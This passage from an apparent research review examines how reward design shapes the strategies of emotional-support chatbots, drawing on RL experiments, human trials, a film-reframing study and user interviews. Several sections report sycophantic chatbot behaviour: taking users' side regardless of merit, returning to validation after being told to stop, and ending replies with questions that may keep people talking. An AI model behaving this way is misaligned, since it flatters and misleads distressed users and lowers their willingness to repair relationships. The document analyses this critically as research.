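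Suppose six of the ten replies ask a question and four make a suggestion. The scaled entropy is about 0.32. If the human supporter asked a question, the reward is $0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28$, and it would reach 2 if all ten replies asked one. If the human offered reassurance instead, the reward is $0 + 0.32$, and it would fall to 0 if all ten replies asked a question. A small KL penalty also applies. The published formula gives all ten replies the same value for both parts of the reward, but GRPO learns from differences between replies in a group, so the actual program presumably scores replies individually in some way the formula omits.

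The results for ESConv compare this reward with one for correct strategies and formatting alone.

| Training | Preference bias, Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | Preference bias, Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 8.1 | 2.34 | 7.6 |
| None, two examples in the prompt | 1.19 | 12.4 | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| Imitation | 1.79 | 22.1 | 1.30 | 21.8 |
| Imitation, then reward for correctness | 1.73 | 26.3 | 1.27 | 22.7 |
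| Imitation, then accuracy and entropy | 1.12 | 26.2 | 1.03 | 24.3 |

For Qwen, the two rewards led to almost the same agreement with human choices but very different levels of bias. Reinforcement learning with the correctness reward hardly reduced the bias left by imitation, while the combined reward cut it by more than a third. The mix of strategies an agent uses can therefore depend heavily on how the reward treats variety, even when the reward is not based on seekers' feelings.

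Zhou and colleagues write that imitation and the correctness reward increase preference bias, but models trained with either method had lower bias scores than the untrained models. Their scores were higher only than those of some prompting methods. For Llama, including two examples in the prompt reduced bias more than any of the training did, though the model then chose the human supporter's strategy much less often.

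Three people compared replies to 50 conversations and judged those from the combined reward more effective by 39% to 27%. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether questions, suggestions or reassurance became more common. The method suggests a remedy for poor exploration. When none of the sampled replies helps the seeker, a mood reward could add a bonus for variety, which would give the agent a reason to try challenging the seeker or asking a question.

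### Reactions and written critiques

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a method called RAPO to try to show an agent why a seeker was unhappy, which it can't learn from a single score. For each conversation, the agent writes several replies and a user simulator reacts to each. A critic model then compares all the replies and reactions, ranks and scores them, and writes a critique of each reply.

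GRPO uses the scores as usual. A second step uses the critiques and focuses on the worst reply in each group. The researchers give the model the seeker's reaction and the critique, and record which words become more likely. They then train the model to make the same adjustments without that information. If the critique was that the advice came too early, the model can learn to delay advice, whereas a low score alone might teach it to avoid advice altogether.

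They also use GPT-4o to remove much of the generic comfort from the training data. It selects the turns in each ESConv conversation that changed the seeker's emotional state or the direction of the conversation, and leaves out stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel".

In one of their tests, EmoHarbor, GPT-4o plays the seekers and gives separate ratings, from 1 to 5, for solving the problem and improving the seeker's mood. The table compares RAPO with GRPO based on expert criteria for good support.

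| Base model | Training | Problem resolution | Mood improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1.69 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Expert criteria | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAPO | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | Expert criteria | 1.99 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | RAPO | 2.03 | 1.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | Expert criteria | 2.03 | 1.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAPO | 2.46 | 2.05 |

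RAPO improved problem resolution more than mood in all three models. The difference was largest for Llama, where problem resolution rose by 0.43 and mood by 0.05. If the reward had pushed agents to comfort people at the expense of their problems, mood should have improved more. Training on expert criteria lowered the mood rating each time, so replies that look supportive to a judge don't necessarily make a simulated seeker feel better.

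It is less clear that the seekers' reactions caused the improvement. When Ye and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with expert criteria in place of the reactions but kept the critiques, the ratings were slightly higher than the full version's, at 1.90 for problem resolution and 1.28 for mood. With the reactions but without the step that learns from critiques, they were 1.87 and 1.24. Without either component, problem resolution fell to 1.76 and mood was 1.25. Either component alone therefore seems to produce the whole gain in problem resolution, though differences this small could be noise. People who compared replies preferred the full version, but they did not rate problem-solving separately.

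The simulator limits what RAPO can learn from seekers' reactions. Its training seekers come from ESC-Role, one of the existing simulators with which supporter models scored uniformly high in tests by Heo and colleagues. The critic also gets only one reaction to each reply, so it can't take into account whether a question leads to better advice two turns later. It may still recognise a good question, but it has to do so without evidence of the outcome.

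RAPO's main results are outcome ratings, not measures of how often the agent used each strategy, so they don't show which strategies improved problem resolution. Each reply in training begins with a written rationale for its strategy, so the researchers already have much of the data they would need to count strategies.

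## What tests with people show

Most of the agents described so far learned from simulated seekers, so their results depend on how well a language model predicts what would comfort a person. Experiments with people can check whether an agent trained to reduce distress actually does so, and whether validation brings more relief than other replies. In one such experiment, Hong and colleagues tested a counselling agent trained on the fall in ESConv's 1–5 distress rating. They report that it made more suggestions than the agents they compared it with, which is a counterexample to the idea that a relief reward produces mostly comfort.

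### An agent that learned to suggest

The training data combined ESConv's conversations with the hindsight rewrites described earlier. For each conversation, GPT-3.5 suggested better versions of three supporter messages, and Hong and colleagues randomly chose one of them to use. These additions made the dataset five times its original size.

The agent, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, learned from this fixed collection rather than by talking to anyone. Its final policy has the same form as the earlier KL formula, but applied to single words instead of strategies.

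Fifteen people then held three conversations with each of five agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each person chose a problem from ESConv, such as depression or a job crisis, and talked about it in every conversation. They scored the agents from 1 to 5. "Helpfulness" meant how well the agent identified solutions.

| Agent | Comforting | Helpfulness | Fall in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
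| GPT-3.5, prompted to reason first | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Imitation of the best quarter of ESConv | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best quarter of the rewritten dataset | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the rewritten dataset | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The last agent scored highest for helpfulness and relief. People also rated it as comforting as the agent trained on GPT-3.5's own dialogues, which mostly empathised, so its better suggestions didn't make it less comforting.

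The last agent's lead in relief is uncertain, though. It scored 0.3 higher than the next-best agent, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. If all 45 conversations with each agent were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 0 to 0.6. Ratings from the same person are probably related, which could widen the interval, but everyone rated every agent, which could narrow it. The 0.8 difference in helpfulness is more certain, because its interval would stay above zero even if each agent had only 15 independent ratings.

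The conversations were also artificial. Participants who completed the study talked about the same problem 15 times, so the fall in distress would mean little unless they felt upset again at the start of each conversation. Since the problems came from a dataset, some participants may have been acting. The models are also old. A stronger model might have given good suggestions without this training, so the training might have helped it less.

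### The same reward with different data

Two of the five agents were trained to reduce distress with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, but one mostly empathised and the other made suggestions. The main difference was the conversations they learned from, so a reward for reducing distress doesn't determine the mix of strategies by itself, at least when an agent learns from a fixed collection of conversations.

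This fits the earlier argument about exploration if GPT-3.5's own dialogues contained few well-timed suggestions. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have written seekers who cheered up whatever the supporter wrote, which would have made reassurance look as effective as any other strategy. Hong and colleagues don't report how often each strategy appears in either dataset, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

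The agent that imitated the best quarter of the rewritten dataset is the best comparison for isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, which added 0.8 to helpfulness and 0.4 to comforting. But this comparison understates the reward's total contribution, because the researchers used the same reward to choose the conversations that agent imitated.

Sample conversations with the two agents suggest how their strategies differed. The imitating agent asks a question in each of its three replies. The other agent asks what is causing the stress and what helps the person relax, then recommends talking to friends, breathing exercises, meditation and music. Asking questions early and giving advice later is roughly what one would expect from an agent trained on the final mood. However, in the second conversation the person asks what to do, so advice is the obvious reply.

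The one published example of GPT-3.5's rewriting of the data gives little support for the possibility that the model itself supplied the suggestions. In the example, a student feels pressured by their parents, and all three replacement messages express support and end with a question. One removes an instruction to go ahead with a plan, and another turns a warning not to wait into a question about when the student might contact a counsellor. The continuation then includes a recommendation to look online for free counselling centres, so some advice may have entered the data at that stage.

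GPT-3.5 also generated the rewards for the rewritten conversations. If those rewards reflected an assumption that advice relieves people, the agent would have learned that assumption. The participants' ratings suggest that it was roughly right, but measuring how much of the change came from the reward would require counting the strategies in the data and in both agents' replies.

### Comfort and reframing after a distressing film

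A reward for relief favours validation only if validation relieves people more than the alternatives do. Psychologists have tested this by varying how a listener responds. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, had 89 people watch a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling, who was a psychology student secretly following instructions on how to respond.

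Half of the listeners were told to be empathic and sympathetic, and the other half to remain emotionally neutral. Within each half, some were also told to reframe the film, for example by explaining that such footage had led to stricter laws and the closure of the livestock markets. The others kept their opinions to themselves. Participants filled in questionnaires straight after the conversation, and again two days later after watching the film a second time.

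| Measure | Warm, with reframing | Warm only | Neutral, with reframing | Neutral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset, straight after (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset, two days later (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to listener, straight after (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Benefit of the conversation, two days later (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

Reframing made people about 0.9 points less upset straight after the conversation and 1.4 points less upset two days later. Warm listeners left people about 0.8 points more upset than neutral ones did straight after the conversation, but this difference was no longer significant after two days. A reward based on this distress rating would have favoured reframing even if the rating was taken straight after the conversation.

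Other measures would have favoured warmth. People felt closer to warm listeners and less lonely straight after talking to them. They also tended to rate those conversations as more beneficial, although this difference was only marginally significant. The benefit rating was based on three statements, including that the conversation had made them feel better and had reduced their negative feelings, yet people with warm listeners did not report less distress.

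Nils and Rimé think that people mistake the comfort of being listened to for recovery from the emotion. If so, the wording of a reward matters a great deal, because asking "How upset are you now?" would reward reframing, while asking "Did this conversation help?" might reward warmth. ESConv's rating is closer to the first question. RLVER's emotion score also includes whether the character enjoys the conversation, so it may favour warmth more than a rating of distress alone would.

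In earlier research that they review, problem-solving responses similarly tended to reduce negative feelings, while emotional support increased positive ones. An agent rewarded for reducing sadness could therefore learn a different strategy from one rewarded for increasing cheerfulness, even though both rewards seem to measure mood.

Nils and Rimé also describe a 2004 experiment in which Lepore and colleagues had people watch an upsetting film and then talk to a challenging listener, talk to a validating one, talk alone or not talk at all. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who didn't talk. This doesn't show that challenge beat validation, because the challenge group could differ significantly from the silent group without differing significantly from the validation group.

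These results apply only partly to people seeking emotional support. A film about other people's suffering doesn't threaten the viewer's job or marriage, and the viewer isn't to blame for what happens in it. The reframing also included good news that the viewer might not have known. A supporter may have nothing comparable to offer someone who has just been made redundant.

Reframing here differs from challenge because it disputes how bleak the situation is, whereas a challenge to the seeker who missed her sister's rehearsal would dispute her view of her own behaviour. Listeners who reframed were also instructed to say that the person's emotions were normal and legitimate, so even the neutral listeners who reframed the film were supposed to offer some validation. All listeners asked the same set of questions, so the experiment can't show whether questions help.

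Timing may also matter more in real life. Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may be most appropriate soon after an upsetting event, when people aren't ready to change how they see it, and that reframing may work better later. Their participants benefited from reframing within minutes of watching the film, but they had much less at stake than people upset by a recent event in their own lives. If an agent is trained on people in the middle of a crisis, early reframing could lower its reward.

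### When a chatbot takes the user's side

When someone is upset about a conflict with another person, a reply can make them feel better by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how this affects people's view of the conflict. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute posted on "Am I the Asshole?" where the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. They then read a GPT-4o reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the comment.

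In a second experiment, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how the affirming version changed the average ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the opposing version.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
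|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair combined the intentions to apologise, to do something to make things better, and to change something about oneself. Cheng and colleagues also found that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which may partly explain the effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in a *Science* article with the same title, which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

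The first experiment also varied tone, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. Whether participants thought they were in the right depended on whether the reply took their side, and tone made no difference. This supports separating warmth from endorsement. However, a friendly tone isn't quite the same as acknowledging someone's feelings, so the experiment didn't test the effect of emotional validation.

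In the conversations about their own conflicts, people rated the affirming model's replies 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings could make an agent affirm users more often. Suppose an agent initially affirms half of its users and opposes the other half, and its reward is the quality rating rescaled to a 0–1 range. The 0.46-point difference becomes about 0.077, and by the KL formula, training would raise the affirming share to 68% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 82% at $\beta = 0.05$.

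None of the outcomes that Cheng and colleagues describe measures mood, and people can like a reply without feeling less distressed. Their evidence is therefore more directly relevant to training on user ratings than to rewards for reducing distress. They also chose fairly minor conflicts for the second experiment to avoid upsetting participants, so most of them were probably not seeking relief from strong emotions.

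The comparison also exaggerates the choice that a developer faces. The affirming model endorsed people about as often as commercial models do, but the opposing model was told to treat everyone's actions as morally unacceptable. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much the affirming model made people feel justified and how much the opposing model made them doubt themselves. The opposing model lost only 0.46 points for quality despite its harsh instructions, so a model that challenged people more kindly might lose less, or nothing.

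Being less willing to apologise isn't always a mistake. Reddit users had given a verdict on the imagined disputes, but the personal ones were known only from the participants' own accounts, so some of those participants may have had little to apologise for.

A reward that relies on users to notice one-sided replies would probably fail. Participants described the affirming and opposing models as objective or fair about equally often. If people can't tell that a reply has left out the other side, the omission won't lower their quality ratings or their mood.

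### What people want from a chatbot

In the experiments, researchers assign people a style of reply, whereas regular users can ask for the style they want. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Some also kept diaries for four weeks or took part in focus groups and later interviews.

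Several users described their chatbot as a "yes-man". One felt that it would say she was right whatever she told it, and another wished it would argue with her more. Many had given their chatbots standing instructions not to flatter them. But Vecchione and colleagues report that users had to keep correcting the chatbots, which challenged them only when asked and then went back to validating them. They point out that this effort is hardest when someone is distressed, which is also when unquestioning agreement may do the most harm.

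Asking more questions did not always help. One participant said a chatbot's continued questions made her "spiral worse", and a conversation with a human therapist later resolved the problem. Others saw the questions at the end of replies as a way to keep them talking. These would be counted as questioning in a tally of strategies, although they may do little to explore the person's problem.

In one man's experience, therapists named the problem, offered two or three fixes and moved on. He preferred a chatbot that talked through his emotions with him. But he also described his chatbot use as an addiction, so his preference is weak evidence that the chatbot's replies were good for him.

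Vecchione and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this behaviour, but interviews can't establish how a company trained its model. The participants used products shaped by many kinds of training and by system prompts, so their accounts don't isolate the effect of any reward. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and self-selected and that they began with a critical view of how society governs these systems. They also excluded people in acute distress, who might have wanted something different.

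*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. It found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. Others complained about the lack of pushback. One user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request, which fed the anxiety. In that case the unhelpful reply gave information rather than comfort, and a good supporter might have questioned the request.

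Because of these differences, the mix of users in training matters, as it did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. According to Nils and Rimé, people who talk about upsetting events mostly say they want support, validation or consolation, and only a few mention wanting a new perspective. But someone can want comfort without wanting to hear that they did nothing wrong. Noshin and colleagues can't tell us how many people want that either, because they found the posts they studied by searching for words related to sycophancy, which would over-represent people with strong views about it.
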